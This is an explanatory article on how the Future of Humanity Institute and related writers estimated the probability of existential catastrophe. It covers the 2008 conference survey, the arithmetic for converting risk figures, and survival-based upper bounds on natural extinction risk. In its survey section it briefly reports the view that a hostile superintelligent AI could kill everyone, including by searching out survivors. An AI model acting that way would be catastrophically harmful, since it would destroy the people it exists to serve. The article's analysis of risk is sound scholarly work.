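# How the Future of Humanity Institute Put Numbers on Existential Risk

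## What a probability of existential catastrophe means

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied big questions about humanity's future, above all the dangers that could end it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and staffed it with philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. It had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, its home within the university, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. Its researchers tried to estimate how likely humanity is to go extinct or permanently lose its future in some other way. They surveyed participants at a conference in 2008, and in 2020 FHI researcher Toby Ord published the best-known estimate, one in six for the coming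 century.

FHI wanted numbers so that it could compare dangers and decide which to work on. Anders Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), lists among FHI's core questions how likely the different risks are and how to prioritise between them. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake, so the case for studying the subject never depended on a precise total probability. Choosing between dangers is harder without figures, especially when a technology lowers one risk and raises another. Bostrom thought, for example, that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity, but also that building them early could help against other threats. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*,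 a review of 67 published estimates, hold that such trade-offs require quantifying the risks on both sides.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction risk is the risk that no humans are left alive. The standard example is the impact of a large asteroid. Bostrom estimated that the asteroid would have to be more than one kilometre in diameter, and probably between three and ten, to cause extinction.

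Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord later put the same idea more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, by a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or by a permanent dystopia. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even with billions of people alive under it. The loss must be permanent, so Bostrom did not count a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, which he classed as a horror that humanity could survive and recover from.

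A global catastrophic risk is a looser idea, and most disasters of this type would not end humanity. The Oxford Martin School's page for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, describes such a risk as the potential for death and destruction on a global scale, and adds that wars and plagues have caused both on that scale more than once.

The same event can fall under any of these headings, depending on what follows. Suppose the United States and Russia fight an all-out nuclear war. If the survivors rebuild, the war was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If they live on but never advance beyond a stone-age level, it was an existential catastrophe without extinction. If they all die in the cold and famine that follow, it was an existential catastrophe through extinction. Bostrom counted such a war as an existential risk because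 nobody could be sure that humanity would recover. He did not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan because he thought it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential, though it would be terrible for the cities attacked.

The philosopher John Leslie, whose own estimate appears below, counted the complete replacement of humans by computers as a route to extinction, though some people would welcome it. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans specifically, so under it this outcome might not be a catastrophe if the successors had lives worth living. FHI researchers mostly ignored this case in their estimates and treated extinction as one part of existential catastrophe. A person's figure for existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as their figure for extinction, given the same period and assumptions. A survey that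 reports 5% for extinction and a book that reports 15% for existential catastrophe may not disagree.

### Frequencies and credences

In this literature, "probability" can mean either a frequency, found by counting how often something has happened over a number of years or trials, or a credence, which is how strongly someone believes that something will happen. Someone with a credence of one in six in a catastrophe is as confident that it will happen as they would be that a fair die will land on four.

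Researchers can estimate how often some natural hazards occur. Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or roughly a one in 5,000 chance per century. To estimate the chance of extinction from these impacts, one also needs the share that would kill everyone. No record supplies that share, so even this estimate depends partly on judgement.

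Human extinction has no past cases to count. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can put apocalyptic predictions to the test, "at least not more than once". A probability of extinction is therefore mostly a degree of belief. Bostrom openly accepted this and defined the probability of a risk as the best current subjective estimate of it. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, so in one sense the danger was zero. Bostrom still calls the test the first human-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide didn't know enough to rule out the disaster.

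A credence is subjective but not arbitrary. On the Bayesian account, which dominates this field, a person starts with a prior (a credence held before looking at the evidence) and revises it by Bayes' theorem, which determines how far each new piece of evidence should move it. The person must also give reasons, which others can challenge. In most sciences the choice of prior hardly matters, because the accumulated evidence outweighs it. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about existential risk is so sparse that the prior keeps a disproportionate influence on the answer. Two careful people can therefore read the same papers and still hold very different credences.

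Calculated probabilities can also differ widely. Their review includes estimates of the chance that laboratory research on modified influenza viruses will start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it escapes containment. Ron Fouchier used the same simple model, but the two results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

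Future events will not easily settle who was right. If humanity is flourishing in 2120, that will not refute Ord's one in six estimate of existential catastrophe, because he also thought survival was more likely. Critics also dispute whether it is worth assigning probabilities to such events.

Most of these credences are also conditional. Beard and colleagues generally read risk estimates as assuming business as usual, meaning that people keep putting about as much effort into countering the danger as they do now. A warning can therefore turn out to be false because people heeded it. Beard and colleagues suspect that the assumption usually overstates the risk, but they accept that it could understate it, because economic growth can make global systems more fragile.

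### Yearly and century figures

Some authors give a risk per year and others a risk per century. To convert one into the other, let *p* be the probability of catastrophe in a single year. The probability of getting through that year is 1 − *p*. If the risk is the same every year, the probability of getting through a hundred years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself a hundred times. The probability *P* of catastrophe at some point in the century is whatever remains:

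P = 1 − (1 − p)^100

A constant risk of 0.1% a year amounts to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, over a century. A risk of P per century is equivalent to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100). For example, a one-in-six risk per century leaves a five-in-six chance of avoiding catastrophe. The hundredth root of 5/6 is about 0.99818, so the yearly risk is about 0.18%.

Converting between annual risk and risk per century by multiplying or dividing by a hundred is nearly accurate when the risk is small, but badly wrong when it is large. A risk of 1% a year amounts to 63% over a century, not 100%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it.

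The formula makes the strong assumption that risk is constant. If a risk of 0.1% a year held for the next 10,000 years, humanity's chance of lasting that long would be about one in 22,000. Someone who expects a few dangerous decades followed by a long period of safety could accept the same figure for this century but reject that conclusion. A yearly rate that comes from a century estimate is best read as an average over the hundred years.

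### Early guesses by single authors

Before FHI ran any surveys, a few writers had published their own figures. People often cite these together as if they measured the same thing.

Leslie's figures concern extinction within five hundred years. In a newspaper article, *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) explained that he first put the risk at about 5%, a "guesstimate" he reached by considering nuclear war, engineered disease, ozone loss and other threats. He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which he credited to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. The argument starts from the observation that roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born are alive today. If humanity ends soon, our place in its history is fairly ordinary, but if it lasts many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we do, which would make our place extraordinary.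 Bayesian reasoning favours the hypothesis that makes our place less surprising, so the argument raises the probability of an early end.

Raising the probability of doom from 5% to 40%, as Leslie did, multiplies the odds by about 13. His illustration of the argument, one in ten against one in 10,000, would multiply them by a thousand and raise 5% to 98%. He evidently discounted the argument a good deal, but the article gives no calculation for the 40% figure. Bostrom rejected applying the argument to our actual situation. Beard and colleagues report that different versions of it have produced wildly different results, including a 20% chance of not surviving the next century and a chance below 2.5% of not surviving the next 5,100 years.

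Leslie's book of the same year, *The End of the World*, gives a milder figure. In his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), Ronald Bracewell quotes Leslie as feeling "inclined to say" that the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries is "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of 30% or more. Bracewell, an electrical engineer, complained that Leslie wrote long chapters on separate dangers but declined to combine them. He said any actuary knows how to do this for independent dangers, by multiplying the chances of surviving each. Leslie later wrote, in *Risking human extinction* (1999), that humans "may well have a good chance" of lasting the five centuries, despite everything.

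The astronomer Martin Rees gave the most misquoted number of the group in *Our Final Century* (2003). He gave "our present civilisation on earth" at best an even chance of lasting until 2100, in a sentence that Tickell quotes and disagrees with in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. A civilisation can fall without the species dying out. In an essay to accompany the book, Rees wrote of engineered viruses that could wipe out populations, but he also described a slower decline, in which lone fanatics with no terror network commit outrage after outrage and the disruption spreads until society "corrodes and regresses". Penguin blurred the difference on its page for the book, which gives the subtitle as "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". A Reuters story of June 2003, reprinted by the website Brothers Judd, reported the figure as a chance of about 50% of an "apocalyptic disaster".

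In the 2002 paper, Bostrom surveyed the dangers one by one, added some indirect arguments, and gave his "subjective opinion" that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% would be misguided, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The 25% is a lower bound with no date attached, and it covers all forms of existential disaster, including those in which people survive but lose their potential. Anyone who cites it as a 25% chance of extinction this century is adding a time limit and a restriction to extinction that Bostrom did not give.

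The last of these figures, a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, began as an assumption, not a forecast. It comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which had to decide how much weight to give the welfare of people not yet born. Its lead author, the economist Nicholas Stern, refused on ethical grounds to count future people for less merely because they come later. He did allow for the chance that they might never exist, and he assumed the 0.1% figure for this purpose. The assumption also keeps the sum of all future benefits from being infinite. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!*, a news item on a 2016 report by FHI and the Global Priorities Project, presents the figure as a finding. It says "scientists have suggested" a risk of 0.1% a year, and perhaps as much as 0.2%. It also repeats the report's comparison that a person would be over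 five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

The conversion formula, adjusted for the different periods, puts the figures on one scale:

| Source of the figure | Outcome | Period | Probability | Constant yearly risk | Same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie's article | Extinction | 500 years | 40% | 0.10% | 10% |
| Leslie's book | Extinction | 500 years | 30% or more | 0.07% or more | 7% or more |
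| Rees | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | 50% or more | 0.7% or more | 51% or more |
| Bostrom | Existential disaster | None given | 25% or more | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stern | Extinction | One year | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Leslie's 40% and Stern's 0.1% imply almost the same annual rate. The match doesn't corroborate either figure, because Leslie's rests on the doomsday argument and Stern's is a modelling convenience. Rees's rate is about seven times higher, but for an outcome that is much easier to reach. Bostrom's 25% can't be converted to an annual rate without a time period. It would mean about 0.29% a year over one century, or about 0.03% a year over a thousand years. Bostrom listed his figure next to those of Leslie and Rees in a 2006 article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where he warned that such attempts involve "a large helping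 of subjective judgment".

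## The 2008 conference survey

In 2008, two years after Bostrom's warning about subjective judgement, FHI asked a group of people for their estimates instead of relying on a single author. It did so at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, which it ran at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July. Bostrom thought it might be the first conference to cover the whole range of such risks, according to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, one of three reports by an American magazine journalist whose travel FHI paid for. Hughes (2008) writes in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* that Bostrom and Ćirković organised the conference to bring together contributors to their new book on the subject.

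The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) cover 21 talks. Three were about asteroids, comets and exploding stars. Others dealt with nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, the 1918 influenza, climate change, insurance and the safety of particle physics experiments. Only one talk, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was mainly about artificial intelligence, and one was about advanced nanotechnology. Some speakers were wary of prophecies of doom. Steve Rayner, director of Oxford's James Martin Institute, which co-sponsored the conference, compared modern predictions of catastrophe with medieval millenarianism and Melanesian cargo cults.

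People could register through the conference website, and *Reason*'s reporter described the opening audience as small. At some point during the four days, participants received an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) summarised the answers in five pages and became FHI's first research report.

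### The questions and the answers

The questionnaire listed eight dangers. For each one, participants estimated the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone. They also estimated the overall risk of human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom reported these medians. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the extinction median divided by the median for at least a billion deaths.

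| Danger, up to 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
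| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Overall risk of extinction | n/a | n/a | 19% | n/a |

Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered, what fields the respondents worked in, or whether they had filled in the questionnaire themselves. An appendix to their report shows each answer as a grey dot. A footnote in *Database of existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post, gives the number of respondents as 13, citing the appendix to the review by Beard and colleagues. If all 13 answered a question, the median is the seventh-highest answer, and one or two different respondents could have moved it noticeably.

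The wording of the rows also matters. The war rows count all deaths up to 2100, so it is unsurprising that nearly everyone expected at least a million. The pandemic rows count only the worst single outbreak. Bostrom had told the opening session that HIV/AIDS was killing three million people a year, so a natural pandemic already under way would cause a million further deaths within months. But the median estimate for a natural pandemic killing at least a million was only 60%. Respondents presumably had new outbreaks in mind, though the label was not limited to them.

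The 19% covers about 92 years, which at a constant rate is roughly 0.23% a year, a little over twice the rate that Leslie's article and the Stern Review imply. But a constant rate poorly describes what people at the conference expected. Four days later, Sandberg summed up the discussions in a blog post, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), that described the main extinction risks as low at present but likely to grow. Someone who agreed with him would put most of the 19% late in the century.

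The figure also covers only extinction. Several respondents suggested a totalitarian world government as a danger the questionnaire had left out, but a dictatorship that left people alive would not count toward the 19%.

### Do the rows add up?

The row for all wars already includes nuclear wars, so any total should leave out the separate figure for nuclear wars. The other seven extinction medians are 5%, 5%, 4%, 2%, 0.5%, 0.05% and 0.03%, which add up to 16.58%.

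Simple addition is right if each figure is the chance that this particular danger is the one that finishes humanity, because humanity can die out only once. If each figure is instead the chance that the danger would cause extinction in the absence of the others, and the dangers are independent, one has to multiply the chances of surviving each:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 15.6%

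Both results are lower than the 19% that respondents gave for the overall risk. Unlisted dangers could account for the difference. If the risks are independent, the unlisted ones would need a combined risk of about 4%, the same as the estimate for all wars.

Besides world government, several respondents named climate disasters, ecological or resource crises, and threats that nobody could yet specify. Others mentioned asteroids, physics research, electromagnetic pulses, and contamination brought back by space probes. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no probabilities for any of these. Sandberg put "other bangs", meaning extinction events nobody has thought of yet, among the top concerns. He argued that if disasters explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations, those disasters must be very large and hard to predict, even for a civilisation that suspects they are coming.

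The gap may be wider than 4%, because the listed dangers overlap. Nuclear war accounts for 1 percentage point of the 4% for all wars, and it is hard to see how a war with ordinary weapons could kill everyone. Respondents were probably thinking of future weapons, some of which the survey lists separately. If every extinction by war in their forecasts was also an extinction by nanotech weapons, war would add nothing to the total. The listed dangers would then come to about 12%, and unlisted ones would have to carry a risk of nearly 8%.

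Medians need not add up even when each person's answers do, so none of this shows that any respondent made an arithmetical mistake. For example, three people might each fear a different danger most, and give 10% to that danger and 1% to each of the other two. Each person's total is 12%, but the median for every danger is 1%, so the medians add up to only 3%. The medians can also add up to more than the total. If each person gives 5% to two of the dangers and zero to the third, and each leaves out a different danger, every total is 10% but the medians add up to 15%.

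Beard and colleagues describe a similar problem with multiplication. Multiplying a group's median chance that superintelligence will be built by its median chance that superintelligence would then cause extinction can give a result that differs a lot from the group's median chance of extinction from superintelligence. Finding out whether the 2008 respondents left 2%, 4% or 8% for unlisted dangers would require subtracting each person's listed risks from that person's total. Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish that calculation.

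### AI, nanotech weapons and nuclear bombs

The median estimate for AI is 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction. This suggests respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued much the same in his talk. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, he held that people would have nowhere to hide from a hostile superintelligence and only one chance to build a friendly one. An AI that aimed to kill everyone could search for survivors in remote populations that a virus, spreading without any aim, might miss.

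Still, equal medians don't prove that each respondent gave equal answers, and people tend to round such guesses to figures like 5%. Respondents as a group also didn't treat AI as entirely all-or-nothing. Their median for a million deaths was 10%, which allows for an AI disaster that kills millions and then ends.

The median estimate of extinction risk was the same for nanotech weapons as for AI. These hypothetical weapons would be made by molecular manufacturing, in which trillions of tiny machines would build objects atom by atom. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology described desktop factories that could turn simple raw materials into almost anything, including weapons far more powerful than today's. They thought such weapons would give each side a strong reason to strike first. Phoenix also suspected that attack would be much easier than defence.

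Oddly, the estimate for extinction is higher for nanotech weapons (5%) than for all wars (4%). Treder and Phoenix's abstract lists an arms race leading to global war among the main dangers of the technology, and deaths in that war would belong in both rows. Wars have the higher estimates for a million deaths (98% against 25%) and a billion deaths (30% against 10%).

The median for nanotech weapons can be higher than the median for war without contradiction, because nanotech weapons could also kill outside war. Phoenix and Treder warned that individuals with their own factories could do enormous damage, and killings by one person would not count as a war. Missing answers could also explain the difference. If the same people answer both questions and each gives war at least as high a figure as nanotech weapons, the median for war cannot be lower. But if people who doubted that molecular manufacturing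 was possible skipped the nanotech question and answered the one about war, the two medians describe different groups. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people skipped each question.

Respondents were less alarmed by nuclear weapons. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by nuclear war was 1%, though several recommended cutting the number of weapons below the level that could cause an existential catastrophe. According to Reason, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism accepted that neither could cause extinction, but the abstract for Joseph Cirincione's talk on nuclear war describes missile arsenals as a smaller but still deadly threat to the survival of mankind. Sandberg reported that new simulations of nuclear winter, in which most victims die from famine after harvests fail, had renewed worry at the conference.

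Respondents gave a median probability of 1% to nuclear terrorism killing a billion people, though it is hard to see how terrorists with one crude bomb could do so. One possible route is to trick a nuclear power into believing that it is under attack. The arms control expert William Potter warned of this, according to *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008), which covers a workshop held the day after the conference. Potter nonetheless found it implausible that terrorists could threaten human extinction with nuclear means in the near term. If terrorists did set off a war between states, its victims would again belong in more than one row.

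### Weaknesses of the survey

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero. In a group this small, that could change a result a good deal. Suppose nine of 13 people answer a question and four leave it blank because they think the danger is imaginary. The published median would be the fifth-lowest of the nine answers, but counting the blanks as zeros would lower it to the third-lowest.

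Sandberg and Bostrom also suspected unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher probability when its parts are spelled out. For instance, people may give a lower probability for death from any disease than the sum of their separate figures for cancer, heart disease and all other diseases. The bias usually makes the parts add up to more than the whole. The 2008 medians for individual risks add up to less than the median for overall risk, but the bias could still have distorted the answers. The list had two rows for nanotechnology and none for climate change, and a respondent who had just considered eight possible causes of extinction might well have given a higher total than someone who had not seen the list. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say whether the question about overall risk came before or after it.

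Availability, another bias on their list, means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A conference on catastrophe supplies many examples. At the opening, Bostrom had named nanotechnology arms races among the biggest risks. The talks on AI and molecular manufacturing came on the last day, so anyone who filled in the form that Sunday afternoon would have just heard them. But the number of talks can't be the whole explanation, since space had more talks and didn't worry participants much. Sandberg noted that most astronomical threats seemed to be receding.

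The choice of respondents is a bigger problem, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not mention it. People who spend four days discussing the end of civilisation probably think it more likely than colleagues who don't attend. Those who then fill in a voluntary form may be more worried still, or more comfortable giving probabilities. Few of them could have been expert in more than one or two of the eight dangers. An asteroid specialist's guess about superintelligent AI would have counted as much as Yudkowsky's. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, complain that opinion surveys in this field do little to recruit suitable experts or to warn them about known biases. The 2008 participants did hear a talk on the biases that distort thinking about the end of the world, but that may not have been enough for them to correct for those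 biases.

The answers were also not independent, because the participants had listened to the same speakers, several of whom had written chapters for the same book. Pooling guesses works because individual errors tend to cancel out, but shared errors do not. Beard and colleagues point out that surveys completed at conferences can rarely rule out influence between respondents.

The published report gives no reasons for any of the probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether a respondent who put the risk from AI at 5% thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive by 2100 or likely to arrive and fairly safe. Without reasons, the figure is almost impossible to update when the technology changes, and the smallest figures are hard to trust. In a talk at the conference, Sandberg, Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand argued that a calculated probability is suspect if it is much smaller than the chance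 that the argument behind it is wrong. They were discussing scientific calculations, but the point applies even more strongly to guesses. Someone who puts extinction by nuclear terrorism at 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, is assuming that they are very unlikely to have overlooked something.

People at the conference knew of better methods. A workshop the next day, which many of them attended, advised governments to assess catastrophic risks with tools such as prediction markets and the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their answers over several rounds. The FHI questionnaire included none of these steps. Sandberg was blunter in his blog post than in the report he wrote with Bostrom, writing that simply asking people for likelihoods is to "invite cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability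 with concern".

The survey has so many defects that its medians are best read as a record of what a few worried and well-informed people thought in July 2008. The order of the dangers is probably more informative than the percentages, and even the order is doubtful where the figures are close. The survey nevertheless became a standard reference, largely because there was so little else. *Database of existential risk estimates* guesses that most of its readers had already seen the survey's figures, and says that they probably influenced its author's choice of career. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, by another forum user, admits that its best support for a 10% estimate was this survey, whose own total was nearly twice as high. Later work on biological risk reused the survey's 2% figure for engineered pandemics, and FHI later surveyed AI researchers instead of a mixed conference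 audience.

### Nanotechnology after 2008

The survey's ranking of nanotechnology has held up worst. In 2008, nanotech weapons tied with AI for first place, and nanotech accidents added another 0.5%. Ord's 2020 table has no separate row for nanotechnology, which falls under "other anthropogenic risks". Ord gave these a combined probability of one in 50, or 2%. That is less than half of what the 2008 respondents gave nanotech weapons alone, even though Ord's figure covers existential catastrophe and theirs only extinction.

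Timing probably explains much of the fall. Phoenix and Treder expected molecular manufacturing within a couple of decades, although they wrote in their abstract that nobody knew how long it would take and that this was a major variable in assessing the risk. When Ord's table appeared twelve years later, nobody had built a desktop nanofactory. A respondent's 5% combines the chance that the technology arrives by 2100 with the chance that it then kills everyone. A respondent who saw a 50% chance of arrival must therefore have seen a 10% chance of extinction after arrival. If that person later lowered the chance of arrival to 10% and changed nothing else, the 5% would fall to 1%. AI moved in the opposite direction, and Ord put its risk at one in ten.

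## Bounding natural risks from humanity's survival so far

Respondents to the 2008 questionnaire had to guess, but natural risks can be estimated from better evidence. *Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for about 2,000 centuries, which would be very surprising if they often caused extinction. FHI researchers used this record to set an upper limit on the total risk from natural causes. In *Will we cause our own extinction?*, a talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Ord (2015) used the fossil record to set a rough limit of 1%. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked out the mathematics in full in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

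They could instead have estimated the risk from each known hazard and added up the results, but any such list might be incomplete. Scientists discovered many of the known hazards only in the past hundred years, and Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that he saw no particular sign that they were running out of new ones to find (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, 2020). The survival record also covers undiscovered hazards, because humanity has been exposed to them for just as long.

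### Deriving the limit

Let μ be the chance that natural causes end humanity in a given year, and suppose it is the same every year. As in the conversion from yearly to century risk, the chance of surviving T years is then (1 − μ)^T. When μ is small, this is very nearly

e^(−μT)

where e is about 2.718. The chance of survival falls quickly as T grows. At a risk of 1% per century, for example, humanity would have had only about one chance in 540 million of lasting 2,000 centuries.

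Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the length of humanity's survival so far to bound the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk is μ, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200,000μ). Setting this chance to 10% and taking logarithms gives μ = 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000. For a survival chance of one in a million, μ is 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000, and any higher risk would make survival even less likely.

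The 200,000-year figure comes from fossils of anatomically modern humans found in Ethiopia. Earlier starting points give a longer record and therefore a tighter limit on natural risk. The table converts the paper's rates into odds.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance | 10% figure, per century |
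|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. The 10% in the first row is the probability that humanity would have survived this long if the risk were as high as 1 in 87,000. It is not the probability that the risk is that high, which also depends on how likely one thought such a risk was before considering humanity's survival. Someone who started out nearly certain that nature was very dangerous could still think so afterwards.

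We can use these limits to test some of the guesses from 2008. The median estimate for extinction by a natural pandemic was 0.05% by 2100, or about 1 in 184,000 a year. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 34% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the shortest record is consistent with the guess. But the genus Homo would have had only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of lasting two million years. Respondents who gave that answer must have either thought pandemics had become more dangerous or not considered the record.

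Even if the risk varied, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. But the argument requires that today's natural risk be no higher than that average. Ord thought it was probably lower, because people now live on many continents, grow many kinds of crops and have better technology. For about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years, humans lived only in Africa, so a change in that continent's climate might have wiped them out.

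### Other species and past disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against extinctions of other animals. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year for a typical species. Other fossil estimates are several times lower. Among humanity's closest relatives, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record.

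All of this fits the limits from the 200,000-year record. The limit of 1 in 870,000, which comes from the two-million-year record, is less secure because the highest mammal estimate exceeds it. Humans may well be safer than a typical mammal, as the authors say, because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything. But the two-million-year record covers the whole genus *Homo*, and *erectus* and *habilis* both disappeared during that time. Using that record means counting the survival of the lineage as the survival of humanity.

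The authors also looked at how often disasters that might kill everyone happen. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions, occur every 20 to 30 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. All these rates are far below the limits.

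Supervolcanoes are harder to reconcile with these limits. By one estimate, an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years. The authors mistakenly say this rate exceeds even their limit of 1 in 14,000. It is lower than that, though it does exceed 1 in 87,000. They argue that such eruptions probably don't threaten extinction. Some researchers think the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity. But people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no population crash at the time.

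### The observation selection effect

An observation selection effect can bias estimates of risk based on humanity's survival so far, because only survivors can look back on their history. If humans lived on thousands of planets and most of those planets suffered a fatal disaster, people on the few that escaped would still see a long and peaceful past and conclude that they were safe.

The time a species needs to develop language, writing and science could affect the survival limit. If that time is long, anyone able to date a fossil would have a long history behind them, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a second event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own record of survival. They then recalculated how likely a 200,000-year record would be among species that reach that moment before going extinct.

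In the simplest version of the model, observers have the same small chance of appearing each year. Even if they would typically take billions of years to appear, the limit of 1 in 87,000 weakens only to about 1 in 50,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The correction is small because, where extinction is common, the few species that develop science do so early. If species typically last 1,000 years and observers typically take a million years to appear, those that appear before extinction will do so after about 1,000 years. They would look back on a much shorter history than humans do.

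The limit fails if observers can almost never appear early. Suppose science always takes exactly 200,000 years to arise. Every species that has science would then be at least 200,000 years old, and we could learn nothing about the risk from a survival record of that length. The authors find such a fixed delay implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about one in 500 million. (They give one in 200 million, another slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Someone who accepts that humanity was that lucky can hardly rule out that science could arise unusually fast. The timetable of human development was also evidently not fixed. The authors note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

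### Disasters that destroy the planet

Bostrom had faced a harder version of this problem with the physicist Max Tegmark. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) considered events that could destroy the Earth, such as a small black hole that swallows it or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that turns everything it touches into more of itself. The worst was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if part of it dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

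Life has existed on Earth for nearly four billion years, but Tegmark and Bostrom argued that this alone doesn't show that events that would destroy the Earth are rare. Even if such events sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, observers would find themselves only in regions that had escaped. There is other evidence about black holes and strangelets, since no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into either. There is no similar evidence about vacuum decay, because nobody could see it destroy another planet before it reached Earth.

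They got round this by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. If vacuum decay were common, it would have destroyed most regions of space before later planets could form there, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. In the calculation, τ is the average time before decay strikes a region, and the share of observers on planets that formed at time t shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/τ). The Earth's late formation rules out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion years at 99.9%. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate at no more than about one per billion years.

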